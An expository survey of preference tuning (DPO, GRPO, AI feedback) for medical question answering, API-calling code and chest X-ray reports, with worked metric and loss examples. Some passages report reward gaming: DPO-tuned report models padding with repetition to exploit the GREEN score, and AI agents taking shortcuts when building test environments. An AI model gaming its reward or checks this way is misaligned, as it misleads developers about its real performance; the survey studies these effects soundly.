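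In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of what such pairs teach. They trained a tiny medical model of 0.1 billion parameters with SFT, then used DPO on pairs of the correct answer with each wrong one. The average difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers rose from 0.10 to 0.54, which means that a correct answer went from typically 1.1 times as probable as a wrong one to 1.7 times. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%. DPO can keep widening the margin on questions that the model already gets right, which reduces the loss without changing the score. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not supply missing knowledge. But a model this small has little room for medical facts, so the result could be different at 8 billion parameters.

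Summarisation is the only task in which AI models wrote both answers. Savage and colleagues always labelled GPT-4's summary as preferred over Llama 2's without comparing the two, so GPT-4 provided examples to imitate but did not judge the pairs. GPT-4 also graded the results, and may have favoured summaries that resembled its own. The gains of 0.13 and 0.10 on a five-point scale are small enough for such a bias to matter.

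Preference pairs can also teach a model the wrong thing when the preferred and rejected answers come from different sources. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tuned models that answer questions about medical images. When the preferred answers were reference texts and the rejected ones came from the model, DPO trained the model to match the length of the references. The model became better at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

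To fix this, they edited the model's own answer, changing only the clinical error, for example by replacing "left lung" with "right lung". They applied the reward only to the changed words and trained the model not to favour the correct answer when noise hid the relevant part of the image. The complete method beat standard DPO by about 5 points on average in each of two models, though this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the edited pairs. The method also needed a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, one measure of report quality fell by 22 points, which fits earlier evidence that very similar pairs can be risky for DPO.

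### The cost of DPO

Savage and colleagues trained each model on a single A100 data-centre GPU. For the infection task, 1,000 training steps took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For the longer discharge notes, SFT took 50 minutes and DPO took 160. DPO took 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as SFT in these examples. The article's overall estimate is 2 to 3 times as long in the abstract and 2 to 4 times in the main text.

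Most of the difference comes from the two algorithms. A training step has a forward pass, which computes the probabilities, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes roughly twice as much compute. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, SFT on one answer takes 3. DPO trains on two answers, which takes 6 units, and also runs both through the reference model, which takes another 2. The total is 8 units, about 2.7 times as much as SFT. A developer who trains on the same pairs for several epochs can store the reference model's probabilities from the first epoch, which brings the ratio closer to 2.

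The practical difference is larger because DPO comes after SFT and has more settings to tune. For the summaries, 1,000 steps of SFT followed by 1,000 of DPO take 210 minutes, compared with 50 for SFT alone. Trying every combination of four learning rates and three values of $\beta$ with DPO would take 32 hours, whereas trying four learning rates with SFT would take a little over three. A hospital with one suitable processor could still do this. The rejected answers take no extra work when they are just wrong labels, but a physician had to read 2,400 messages to provide the correct ones.

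Online reinforcement learning usually takes longer than SFT or DPO because the model must keep generating new answers during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports half an hour for an initial round of SFT and six to eight hours for 60 steps of GRPO. That ratio is probably near the high end, since each training example is a whole conversation with a simulator.

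### Later comparisons

The closest repeat of the exam experiment gave mixed results. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) also removed the options from MedQA questions and used randomly chosen wrong options as the rejected answers. The table shows the share of 500 test questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
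| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% | training failed |

DPO helped only the weakest of the three models. Tanna and Jindal suggest that this is because a random wrong option teaches little to a model that already knows the subject well, but their results don't establish this. They ran DPO once per model, with one learning rate, and the training loss fell almost to zero before rising again, which suggests unstable training. They also don't say whether DPO started from the SFT model, as it did in the study by Savage and colleagues. If it didn't, the table compares DPO with SFT and doesn't show what DPO would add after SFT.

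The scoring is also unclear. Tanna and Jindal describe the match rate as the share of answers that exactly match the answer key. Each exact match would also score 1 on their measure of word overlap, so the average overlap could not be lower than the match rate. Yet after SFT, Phi-3-mini had a match rate of 0.680 and an average overlap of only 0.145. The match rate may instead count any answer that contains the key's wording.

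In their GRPO runs, a program computed part of the reward. It converted the medical terms in the model's answer and in the answer key into standard codes, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same concept but heparin and warfarin did not. If the answer contains three concepts, the key contains two and they share one, the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. This score made up 30% of the reward, and an AI judge's score made up 60%. The published formula for the judge's score is flawed because it depends only on how certain the judge is, so an answer that the judge is certain deserves zero would get full marks. GRPO's lead of 2 points over SFT on Phi-3-mini was not significant.

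*ProMedical* (2026) compares algorithms in a more controlled way, using the same detailed scoring criteria to guide all the methods. DPO had the lowest accuracy, at 72.05%, while PPO reached 74.20%, which is consistent with the advantage of online methods in general chat. The developers preferred GRPO because PPO was unstable.

Researchers working with medical images addressed two possible objections to comparisons between SFT and DPO in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). They tuned each method separately and found that the best learning rate for SFT was 20 times that for DPO. They also varied the number of passes through the data and found that extra training alone did not account for the gains.

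### Treatment decisions from hospital records

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, tested SFT, DPO and GRPO on a more realistic task. They used 8,201 patient records from one hospital in Chengdu, China, and kept 821 of them for the final test. The model had to read each patient's history and test results, explain its reasoning, and then give the type of infertility, a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose.

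The researchers first ran SFT for ten passes over the training records. For DPO and GRPO, they selected 1,678 examples from the records outside the test set, with extra weight on rare treatments and on decisions that the SFT model often got wrong. GRPO's reward came directly from the records. The treatment and the drug regimen each counted for 30% of the reward, and the type of infertility and the dose each counted for 20%. A dose within 25 units of the actual dose earned full credit, and one within 50 units earned half.

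| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on infertility type, treatment and regimen | 76.7% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Answers with at least one correct diagnosis | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Average error in the starting dose, in units | 43.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

DPO made little difference to decisions with a fixed set of options, but it more than halved the score for diagnosis, which the model had to write in its own words. Longer training made the other decisions worse too. Accuracy on treatment fell from 75% after one pass over the pairs to 12% after two, and was only 9.4% in a run of up to ten passes with early stopping on validation loss. Likelihood displacement is one possible cause. Savage and colleagues had some protection against such a decline because they chose their final models by performance on a development set.

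GRPO had the best average accuracy, but its lead over SFT was small. Of the three decisions in that average, it improved only the choice of treatment, by 2.7 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Two fertility specialists then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated SFT slightly higher than GRPO for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of the treatment (4.21 against 4.09), although neither difference was significant after correction. When they chose the best of three answers, they picked SFT's 51% of the time, GRPO's 26%, and the plan from the patient's record 23%. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO training did nothing to preserve good explanations, since its reward covered only the final decisions. The specialists did not agree closely. When they compared only the two models, one preferred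 SFT's answers in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%.

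## Code that calls APIs: feedback from a larger model and from automatic checks

Running a Python script shows whether it stops with an error, so automatic tests can check AI feedback on code, and sometimes replace it. Medical advice rarely allows such a check, because even two fertility specialists can disagree about which treatment plan is better. Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues (2024), in *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs*, trained a small model with an AI judge and then ran the model's code to see whether it had improved. The models are long out of date, but this test was independent of the judge, which is not true of many win rates.

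### Eight questions about each script

The researchers, from Apple and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used part of Gorilla, a dataset for teaching models to call application programming interfaces (APIs). APIs are the functions through which a program uses other people's software. Each of the roughly 9,000 examples pairs a request, such as translating a Russian text, with a Python script that downloads a suitable AI model from the Hugging Face website and runs it. The researchers trained on 90% of the examples and tested on the rest.

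Earlier projects had rewarded models for code that ran or passed tests. Dutta and colleagues thought this would take too many computing resources here, because each script has to download an AI model and load it into memory. They asked GPT-3.5 about the code instead.

1. They ran SFT on GPT-2 Large, a model with 780 million parameters, using the dataset's scripts.
2. The tuned model wrote two scripts for each training request, with different sampling settings.
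3. GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each script. Five ask whether the script is functional, imports everything it needs, calls the right functions, is free of bugs and is sufficient for the task. The other three concern indentation, quotation marks and duplicate parameters.
4. The share of "yes" answers determined which script was preferred, and a reward model learned from these preferences.
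5. PPO then trained the tuned model to earn a higher reward.

Suppose a script passes a variable called `russian_text` to a translation model without defining it, an error the SFT model made. GPT-3.5 might answer "no" to the questions about function, bugs and sufficiency, and "yes" to those about imports, API, indentation and quotation marks. The last answer is also "no", because the script contains no duplicate parameters. Four "yes" answers out of eight give a score of 0.5.

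A faultless script would score only 7/8 (0.875), because the last question asks whether the code uses duplicate parameters, and a "yes" adds to the score even though it reports a fault. This probably did little harm, because duplicate parameters are rare. The equal weights are a bigger concern, since correct quotation marks count as much as the right API. Python's parser could also catch most of the errors that the last three questions check for, without running the script or paying for GPT-3.5. With only nine possible scores, many pairs must have tied, and the researchers don't explain how they handled ties.

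They expected answering narrow questions to be easier for a language model than writing code, which is another appeal to the generation-verification gap. But they did not measure how often GPT-3.5's answers were right. Labelling every training pair by execution would have meant running more than 16,000 scripts, but running a few hundred would have been enough to check GPT-3.5's accuracy.

### How much more code ran

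| Model | Scripts that ran | API-call match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned on Gorilla | 26.9% | 71.68% | 36.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, SFT | 23.4% | 72.96% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, SFT then AI feedback | 27.9% | 73.62% | 42.2 |

The API-call match compares the structure of the call with that of the call in the reference script. CodeBLEU averages four measures of similarity to the whole reference script, covering wording, syntax and how data pass between variables.

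With roughly 900 test requests, the 4.5-point gain means about 40 more scripts ran, which is about twice the sampling error. The gain in API-call match is about six requests and could easily be chance, as could the one-point lead over Llama 7B, which has nine times as many parameters. The comparison with Llama also favours GPT-2, because Gorilla's developers fine-tuned Llama mainly to produce the right API call rather than a complete script.

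Whether a script runs in the Python interpreter doesn't depend on whether it imitates GPT-3.5's style, so this result is cleaner evidence for AI feedback than most of the medical comparisons. However, a script that runs may do the wrong thing, such as translating from the wrong language, and 72% of the scripts still failed.

The evidence comes from one dataset and one small model, and the researchers did not search for good training settings. They also left out SFT on GPT-3.5's own scripts, the baseline needed to test the stronger-teacher objection. It's hard to guess how that baseline would have done. Gorilla's developers had found that even GPT-4 was worse than their fine-tuned Llama at matching requests to API calls, so GPT-3.5 may have been a poor teacher of this skill. It may also have been a poor judge of the skill, which would fit the tiny change in API-call match.

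### Traffic rules in place of a judge

If a developer can state precisely what a good answer must do, a program can rank the answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), Yang, Bhatt and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write driving instructions. They ranked the instructions with a model checker, a program that proves whether a system can ever break a given rule.

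The researchers first had to supply a fixed vocabulary of observations and actions, a description of how each road scene can change, and 15 traffic rules. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One of them is

$$\Box\big(\neg\,\text{turn right} \lor \neg(\text{car from left} \lor \text{pedestrian at right})\big)$$

where $\Box$ means "at every moment", $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". The car must never turn right while another car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right.

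Llama wrote numbered steps for a task, such as turning right at a traffic light, and then rephrased them in the fixed vocabulary. Software converted the steps into a controller, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. The model checker tested the controller against each rule in every situation that the road description allows. In one early answer, the car looked for traffic from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turned. The checker found that the light could turn red and another car could arrive from the left while the car was checking for pedestrians. Yang and colleagues argue that a human reader would be unlikely to notice this.

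The preferred answer in each pair was the one that satisfied more rules for the same task. DPO on about 3,000 such pairs raised the share of rules satisfied from 60% to above 90% and also improved performance on tasks outside the training set. The researchers then ran controllers in a driving simulator and checked five of the rules, all of which held more often after training.

The study used the same 15 rules to rank the training pairs and grade the results. Checking by proof avoids the bias an AI judge can have towards a familiar style, but any gap in the rules affects both training and evaluation. For example, a car that never moved would satisfy all five rules tested in the simulator, because each one either forbids a manoeuvre or requires a stop. The tuned model did not produce this behaviour in the right-turn example, where the car checked for traffic and pedestrians together and then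 turned. The study compares the tuned model only with the untuned one, so SFT on the highest-ranked answers might have done as well as DPO.

### When tests cost too much or teach too little

Developers now routinely run code during training, but this can still require substantial resources. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training a coding agent, a model that carries out a software task through a series of commands. Each reward requires an isolated environment and a full test run after the agent has issued tens to hundreds of commands. The developers used only about 4,000 tasks, although about 10,000 more were available.

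Tests also give a model little to learn from when almost every attempt fails. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared several rewards for diffusion models, which refine a whole program in repeated passes instead of writing it token by token. One reward came from Pylint, which inspects code without running it. One of the models, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, when trained with this reward and 53.9% when trained with a reward from unit tests. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the figures were 15.5% and 14.9%, and the benefit was less consistent in a second model. Skipping the tests saved only about 9% of the time per attempt, so the main advantage was a more informative reward.

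Rewarding code just for parsing did much worse, with 7.3% on LiveCodeBench. The questions about indentation, quotation marks and duplicate parameters in Dutta and colleagues' study check little more than whether code parses. Pylint can also find undefined variables such as `russian_text` and needs little compute, so it would have been a useful baseline for that study. But it can't check whether a script calls a suitable API for the request, so feedback from GPT-3.5 could still have been useful.

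### Review comments

In code review, a developer comments on problems in a colleague's proposed change. Unlike code, these comments can't be run to see whether they are good. *CRScore++* (Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé, 2025) combined an AI judge with automatic checks from a linter similar to Pylint and a detector of "code smells", such as overlong functions.

For SFT, GPT-4o mini wrote reviews of 20,888 Python changes, with the tools' findings in its prompt. The tuned models then wrote 20 reviews for each of 5,000 changes, and GPT-4o mini scored them from 1 to 5. DPO used pairs of reviews whose scores differed by at least 2 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, comprehensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.41 to 0.56 with SFT and to 0.69 with DPO. Conciseness rose from 0.62 to 0.68 with SFT, then fell to 0.57 with DPO.

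GPT-4o mini was the teacher, judge and evaluator, so these gains may partly reflect its own preferences. It rated the reviews as more thorough after DPO but less accurate in their use of the tools' findings. The accuracy score fell for both model sizes in all three programming languages tested, including from 3.59 to 3.29 for the larger model on Python.

In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) started with CodeLlama 7B after SFT on human comments and used PPO to train it further to write code review comments. They gave each comment to a second model that edits code, then based the reward on how closely the edit matched the developer's actual fix. The median BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the human comment, rose from 7.05 to 8.67 out of 100.

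OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no part in the training, preferred the new comments in 70% of 1,000 pairs and the SFT model's in 25%. Its choices matched a human's on 76 of 100 sampled pairs. The SFT baseline and the separate evaluator make this a stronger comparison than the one in *CRScore++*. But the reward would probably be lower for a comment about a real bug that the original reviewer missed, because the comment would lead to a different edit.

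### What newer code models use

From 2025 onwards, research on code models shifted towards reinforcement learning and software agents, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The reward usually comes from tests. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), each task includes a working copy of a software project and two sets of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests check that the model has fixed the problem, and "pass-to-pass" tests check that it hasn't broken anything else.

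Developers have automated much of the work of creating such tasks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes about 30,000 tasks with validated environments. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000, which the model's developers made by inserting bugs into existing projects and keeping the bugs that made tests fail. They also had to filter out faulty checks, because the AI agents that built some of the environments took shortcuts.

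These rewards have produced large gains. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software problems in several programming languages. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, after training on only about 6,000 examples. Neither result shows how well an AI judge would have done on the same tasks.

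Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, made that comparison. They point out that tests from real projects can be too specific or even unrelated to the problem, and that a pass-or-fail result treats all failures alike. Their judge was a reward model that read the record of an attempt and estimated the probability $s$ that it had succeeded. It had learned from attempts labelled by test results, so it still depended on tests. The combined reward was

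$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the attempt passes the tests} \\ s & \text{if it fails them} \\ s - 0.5 & \text{if it is unfinished} \end{cases}$$

Two failed attempts with judge scores of $s = 0.7$ and $s = 0.2$ would both get 0 from the tests alone, but the combined reward is higher for the first. Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, the judge's score can never give a failure a higher reward than a success.

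The model trained with a combined reward from the judge and the tests scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. On four other benchmarks, the judge alone and the tests alone were within 1.3 points of each other, and the combination beat both. A second judge was about as good at picking the best of several attempts, but the model trained with it scored much lower on SWE-bench Live, at 12.0% compared with 20.4% for the first judge. The second judge's scores were poorly calibrated, so a high score did not reliably indicate a correct solution. A developer who tests a judge only on whether it picks the best answer could miss this fault.

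Developers still use AI judges for qualities that tests don't cover. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a judge compared answers on accuracy, usefulness and conversational style, and a model that can read images checked screenshots of web pages for layout and completeness. The developers used these judgements to select training examples, including for SFT, and used execution feedback for reinforcement learning on software tasks.

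## Chest X-ray reports: automatic scores in place of radiologists

A chest X-ray report can't be tested by running it, as code can, but hospitals keep the reports their radiologists have written. A program can compare a model's report with the radiologist's report on the same image, with no new work from a radiologist. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned such comparisons into preference pairs and used them to tune CheXagent, which has 8 billion parameters, and its stronger successor CheXagent-2, which has 3 billion. Both are vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

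### From archived reports to preference pairs

The training cases came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports from an emergency department.

1. The SFT model wrote four reports for each case, using 80,000 cases for CheXagent and about 148,000 for CheXagent-2.
2. A judge scored each report against the radiologist's archived one.
3. The highest-scoring report became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The researchers dropped a case if all four scores were equal.
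4. DPO or one of four related methods trained the model on the pairs for one epoch.

The researchers tried two automatic scores. GREEN uses a language model to count clinical errors, so it is a form of AI feedback. BERTScore, a general-purpose metric, measures how similar two texts are using a small language model's representations of their words, and does not check for clinical errors.

The archived report makes the judge's task easier, as the doctor's reply does in HuatuoGPT's training. Without that report, a judge would have to read the X-ray, and a model that could do so reliably could probably write a good report itself.

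CheXagent had already learned to write reports through SFT. Hein and colleagues tested whether using the archive a second time, as a standard for ranking, improved on the SFT model. They didn't compare this with further SFT on the best of the four sampled reports, which would have shown how much the rejected reports contributed.

### How GREEN scores a report

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and list the differences, then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do the same. Several of them later worked on CheXalign. The model looks for six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and the omission of one that it does. It also separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. The score is

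$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

or 0 if no findings match. A report that matches three findings and makes one significant error scores 0.75.

Six radiologists had already counted the errors in 200 generated reports. On average, two radiologists differed by 0.83 significant errors per report, while GREEN's model differed from a single radiologist by 1.02. GREEN's ranking of the reports correlated more closely with the radiologists' total error counts (0.63) than BERTScore's ranking did (0.49).

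Predicting radiologists' preferences is a harder test, and more relevant to DPO. Two radiologists each chose between two generated reports for 100 X-rays, and Ostmeier and colleagues kept the cases on which they agreed. GREEN gave the higher score to the radiologists' choice in 62% of these cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 75%, so it may do little better than chance. Using GPT-4 to count the errors raised the figure to 68%. When asked directly which report was better, GPT-4 agreed with the radiologists only 23% of the time. This is well below chance for a choice between two reports, and the form of the question may partly explain it.

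CheXalign always pairs the best of four reports with the worst, so its pairs are probably easier to judge than these. For CheXagent, the preferred reports averaged 0.63 on GREEN and the rejected ones 0.26.

### How longer reports win points

The formula rewards guessing. Suppose a report matches two of the four findings in the reference and misses the other two, both significant omissions. Its score is 2/4, or 0.5. Adding one more finding raises the score to 0.75 if the finding is right (three matches, one omission) and lowers it to 0.4 if it is wrong (two matches, three errors). Since a right guess gains 0.25 and a wrong one loses 0.1, adding a finding raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above about 29%. Clinically insignificant errors don't lower the score.

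But most of the extra text in the tuned models' reports was repetition. Repeating a finding can raise the score if GREEN's model counts it as another match. In the example above, counting one finding twice would give 3/5, or 0.6.

The preferred reports in CheXagent's training pairs were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 56.3 words against 52.7. But DPO can greatly amplify a small difference like this. Park, Ermon and colleagues found this with ordinary dialogue and summaries in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The preferred replies in their dialogue data were about 5% longer than the rejected ones, yet the model they trained with DPO gave answers about twice as long as those in the data. Similarly, in Geng and colleagues' experiment, DPO pushed the number of headings far beyond the number in the preferred answers.

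CheXagent's reports averaged 56 words before DPO, and the radiologists' averaged 58. When Hein and colleagues chose the training settings with the highest GREEN score on validation data, DPO produced reports of 140 words. A radiologist would have to read more than twice as much text, much of it repetitive.

### Two ways to control length

Hein and colleagues first changed the score to length-controlled GREEN, which divides the GREEN score by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's length, but only if the report is longer. An 80-word report with a GREEN score of 0.6 and a 50-word reference gets 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. The rule is crude because it penalises a useful extra sentence as much as a repeated one.

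They used this score only to choose the training settings, since ranking all the pairs again and retraining would have taken too much computing. The pairs therefore still favoured longer reports, but the average length after DPO fell from 140 words to 69. All the test results below use settings chosen this way.

The other remedy, which Park and colleagues introduced, changes the DPO loss. They subtract a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and then repeat the usual derivation of DPO. The result is

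$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the implicit reward. The plus sign before $\alpha|y_w|$ looks wrong at first, since it lowers the loss when the preferred answer is longer. But a lower loss means a weaker push. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a preferred answer 60 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length terms add 0.6, and the factor that scales the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.35. If the preferred answer is 60 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.65. The model learns most from pairs in which the better answer won despite being shorter.

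Park and colleagues found that, among models with similar average answer lengths, those trained with this term had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO training is itself sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the data. It changes how the likelihood enters the loss and reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter.

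The table shows some CheXalign results on about 2,300 MIMIC-CXR test cases. The last column averages four F1 scores from CheXbert, a separate program that checks reports for 14 common labels, such as fluid around the lungs.

| Model | Judge | Method | GREEN | Length-controlled GREEN | BERTScore | CheXbert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | None | SFT | 0.249 | 0.218 | 0.856 | 47.9 |
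| CheXagent | GREEN | DPO | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.862 | 51.4 |
| CheXagent | GREEN | Length-controlled DPO | 0.320 | 0.288 | 0.864 | 48.1 |
| CheXagent | GREEN | KTO | 0.328 | 0.293 | 0.867 | 51.7 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | DPO | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.869 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | Length-controlled DPO | 0.283 | 0.259 | 0.871 | 53.0 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | KTO | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.872 | 54.6 |
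| CheXagent-2 | None | SFT | 0.326 | 0.297 | 0.888 | 55.1 |
| CheXagent-2 | GREEN | DPO | 0.387 | 0.339 | 0.891 | 56.4 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore | DPO | 0.352 | 0.326 | 0.896 | 55.0 |

With GREEN as the judge, plain DPO raised CheXagent's GREEN score by 0.076 but its length-controlled score by only 0.045. The length penalty removed about 40% of the gain, even with settings chosen to limit length. Length-controlled DPO kept nearly all of its gain, raising the two scores by 0.071 and 0.070.

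KTO did slightly better than length-controlled DPO on both scores without a length term, although it took 2.2 times as long to train. The researchers also tried ORPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. With GREEN as the judge, all five methods scored between 0.320 and 0.328 on GREEN. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of the methods means little.

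CheXagent-2 is a less clear case. Its preferred reports were 19% longer than its rejected ones, a much bigger difference than CheXagent's. But DPO lengthened the model's reports only from 47 words to 55, still short of the radiologists' average. Some of the added text may be findings that the model used to leave out.

### When the judge changes

Each score rose most when CheXagent was trained on preference pairs judged by that same score. DPO on GREEN's pairs raised GREEN by 0.076, while DPO on BERTScore's pairs raised it by 0.036. BERTScore rose by 0.006 with GREEN's pairs and by 0.013 with its own. Roughly half of the larger gain on each score therefore depended on using the same score for training and testing.

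CheXbert was not used in training, so its scores are more informative. Surprisingly, every method improved CheXagent's CheXbert scores more with BERTScore as the judge than with GREEN, although GREEN is the metric designed for radiology. Hein and colleagues suspect that their models exploited GREEN's weaknesses more. The choice of training pairs may also have mattered, since the preferred and rejected reports differed slightly more in their CheXbert scores when they were chosen using BERTScore. For CheXagent-2, GREEN gave better results than BERTScore, but the differences were small, and only one of the four F1 scores improved significantly with either judge.

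The CheXbert results also cast doubt on length control. Length-controlled DPO on GREEN's pairs seemed clearly successful when measured by length-controlled GREEN, but it raised the CheXbert average only from 47.9 to 48.1. The F1 score rose from 0.620 to 0.666 for an enlarged heart, but fell from 0.493 to 0.430 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.240 to 0.129 for fractures. A developer who checked only GREEN and its length-controlled version would have missed these declines. Length control alone can't explain the poor result, because the same method reached a CheXbert average of 53.0 with BERTScore as the judge.

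### A second dataset, other skills and one radiologist

Hein and colleagues repeated the test on CheXpert Plus, a collection of reports from inpatient and outpatient centres. DPO on GREEN's pairs raised CheXagent's GREEN score from 0.248 to 0.322, almost exactly as on MIMIC-CXR. It raised the length-controlled score only from 0.202 to 0.222, while length-controlled DPO reached 0.268, so the length problem was worse on unfamiliar reports. For CheXagent-2, DPO on GREEN's pairs raised the length-controlled score from 0.304 to 0.320 but slightly lowered BERTScore. These tests used only 208 and 151 cases.

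Preference tuning can also damage skills that the pairs don't cover. The researchers checked six other tasks, including identifying diseases and answering questions about images. Average accuracy stayed at 76.0% for CheXagent and 82.2% for CheXagent-2 after DPO. However, after DPO on GREEN's pairs, CheXagent-2's accuracy on questions about images fell from 83.2% to 80.5%, while its accuracy at identifying single diseases rose from 65.5% to 66.7%.

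The only radiologist evaluation covered three cases, which the researchers picked because they were interesting. One radiologist marked the errors in six reports on each case. In the first, CheXagent-2 missed small amounts of fluid around both lungs, which both DPO versions reported. In the second, the report from the version trained on GREEN's pairs stated twice, six sentences apart, that there was no pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). GREEN seemed the better judge in these cases, contrary to the CheXbert results for CheXagent. Three chosen cases can't settle the question, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the study is incomplete without a larger evaluation by radiologists.

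### Findings that archived reports leave out

All the scores in CheXalign use the archived report as the ground truth. But a radiologist checking the position of an intensive-care patient's breathing tube may not mention a slightly enlarged heart. If the model's report does mention it, GREEN can count it as a false finding. The judge may then reject the model's report, and DPO will train the model to leave the enlarged heart out.

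In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured how often archived reports omit findings. Two radiologists reviewed X-rays from CheXpert, the collection that the CheXpert Plus reports belong to. The archived reports didn't mention 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts the radiologists identified (44%), 21 of the 55 cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (38%), and 16 of the 142 pleural effusions, fluid around the lungs (11%). These rates may be too high, because the researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it was probably there.

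If a report mentions a finding, that is good evidence that the finding is present, but leaving it out is only weak evidence that it is absent. Kobayashi and colleagues adapted DPO to this kind of data, which statisticians call positive-unlabelled.

The researchers started with a report from the model and had a separate language model, GPT-OSS 120B, edit it to agree with the archived report about one finding, such as a small effusion on the left. GPT-OSS 120B then produced two versions, one with the finding and one without. In plain DPO, the preferred version is the one with the finding if the archived report mentions it, and the one without if it doesn't. No AI judge chooses between them, so this is evidence about DPO and not about AI feedback. A radiologist checked 70 of the pairs and considered 97% of them usable.

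### Correcting the loss

Let $z$ be the difference in implicit reward between the version with the finding and the version without it. The loss for an image that really shows the finding should be $-\log \sigma(z)$, and for one that doesn't it should be $-\log \sigma(-z)$. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the share of images that really show the finding. The corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PU}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mentioned}}\big[-\log \sigma(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[-\log \sigma(-z)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mentioned}}\big[-\log \sigma(-z)\big]$$

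The first term uses the images whose reports mention the finding as a sample of all the images that show it. The second term treats every image as if the finding were absent, which is wrong for a share $\alpha$ of them. The third term subtracts an estimate of those images' contribution to the second, leaving the loss for the images that don't show the finding, even though nobody has identified them individually.

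Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a batch of 64 images in which 32 reports mention the finding. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, about 38.4 of the images actually show the finding, and the reports for 6.4 of these omit it. Suppose that whenever the finding is present, the model prefers the version that mentions it with probability 0.9. With perfect labels, the images that show the finding would push the model towards mentioning it with a strength of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06.

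In plain DPO, the images with a mention push the model in the right direction by 32/64 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the hidden cases push it in the wrong direction by 6.4/64 × 0.9 = 0.09. The net push is 0.04 towards leaving out a finding that is present. A few hidden cases can outweigh many correct labels because DPO pushes hardest where the model disagrees with the label, and in the hidden cases the model is right. The correction raises the push from the images with a mention to 0.15, so the net push is 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06 in the right direction, the same as with perfect labels.

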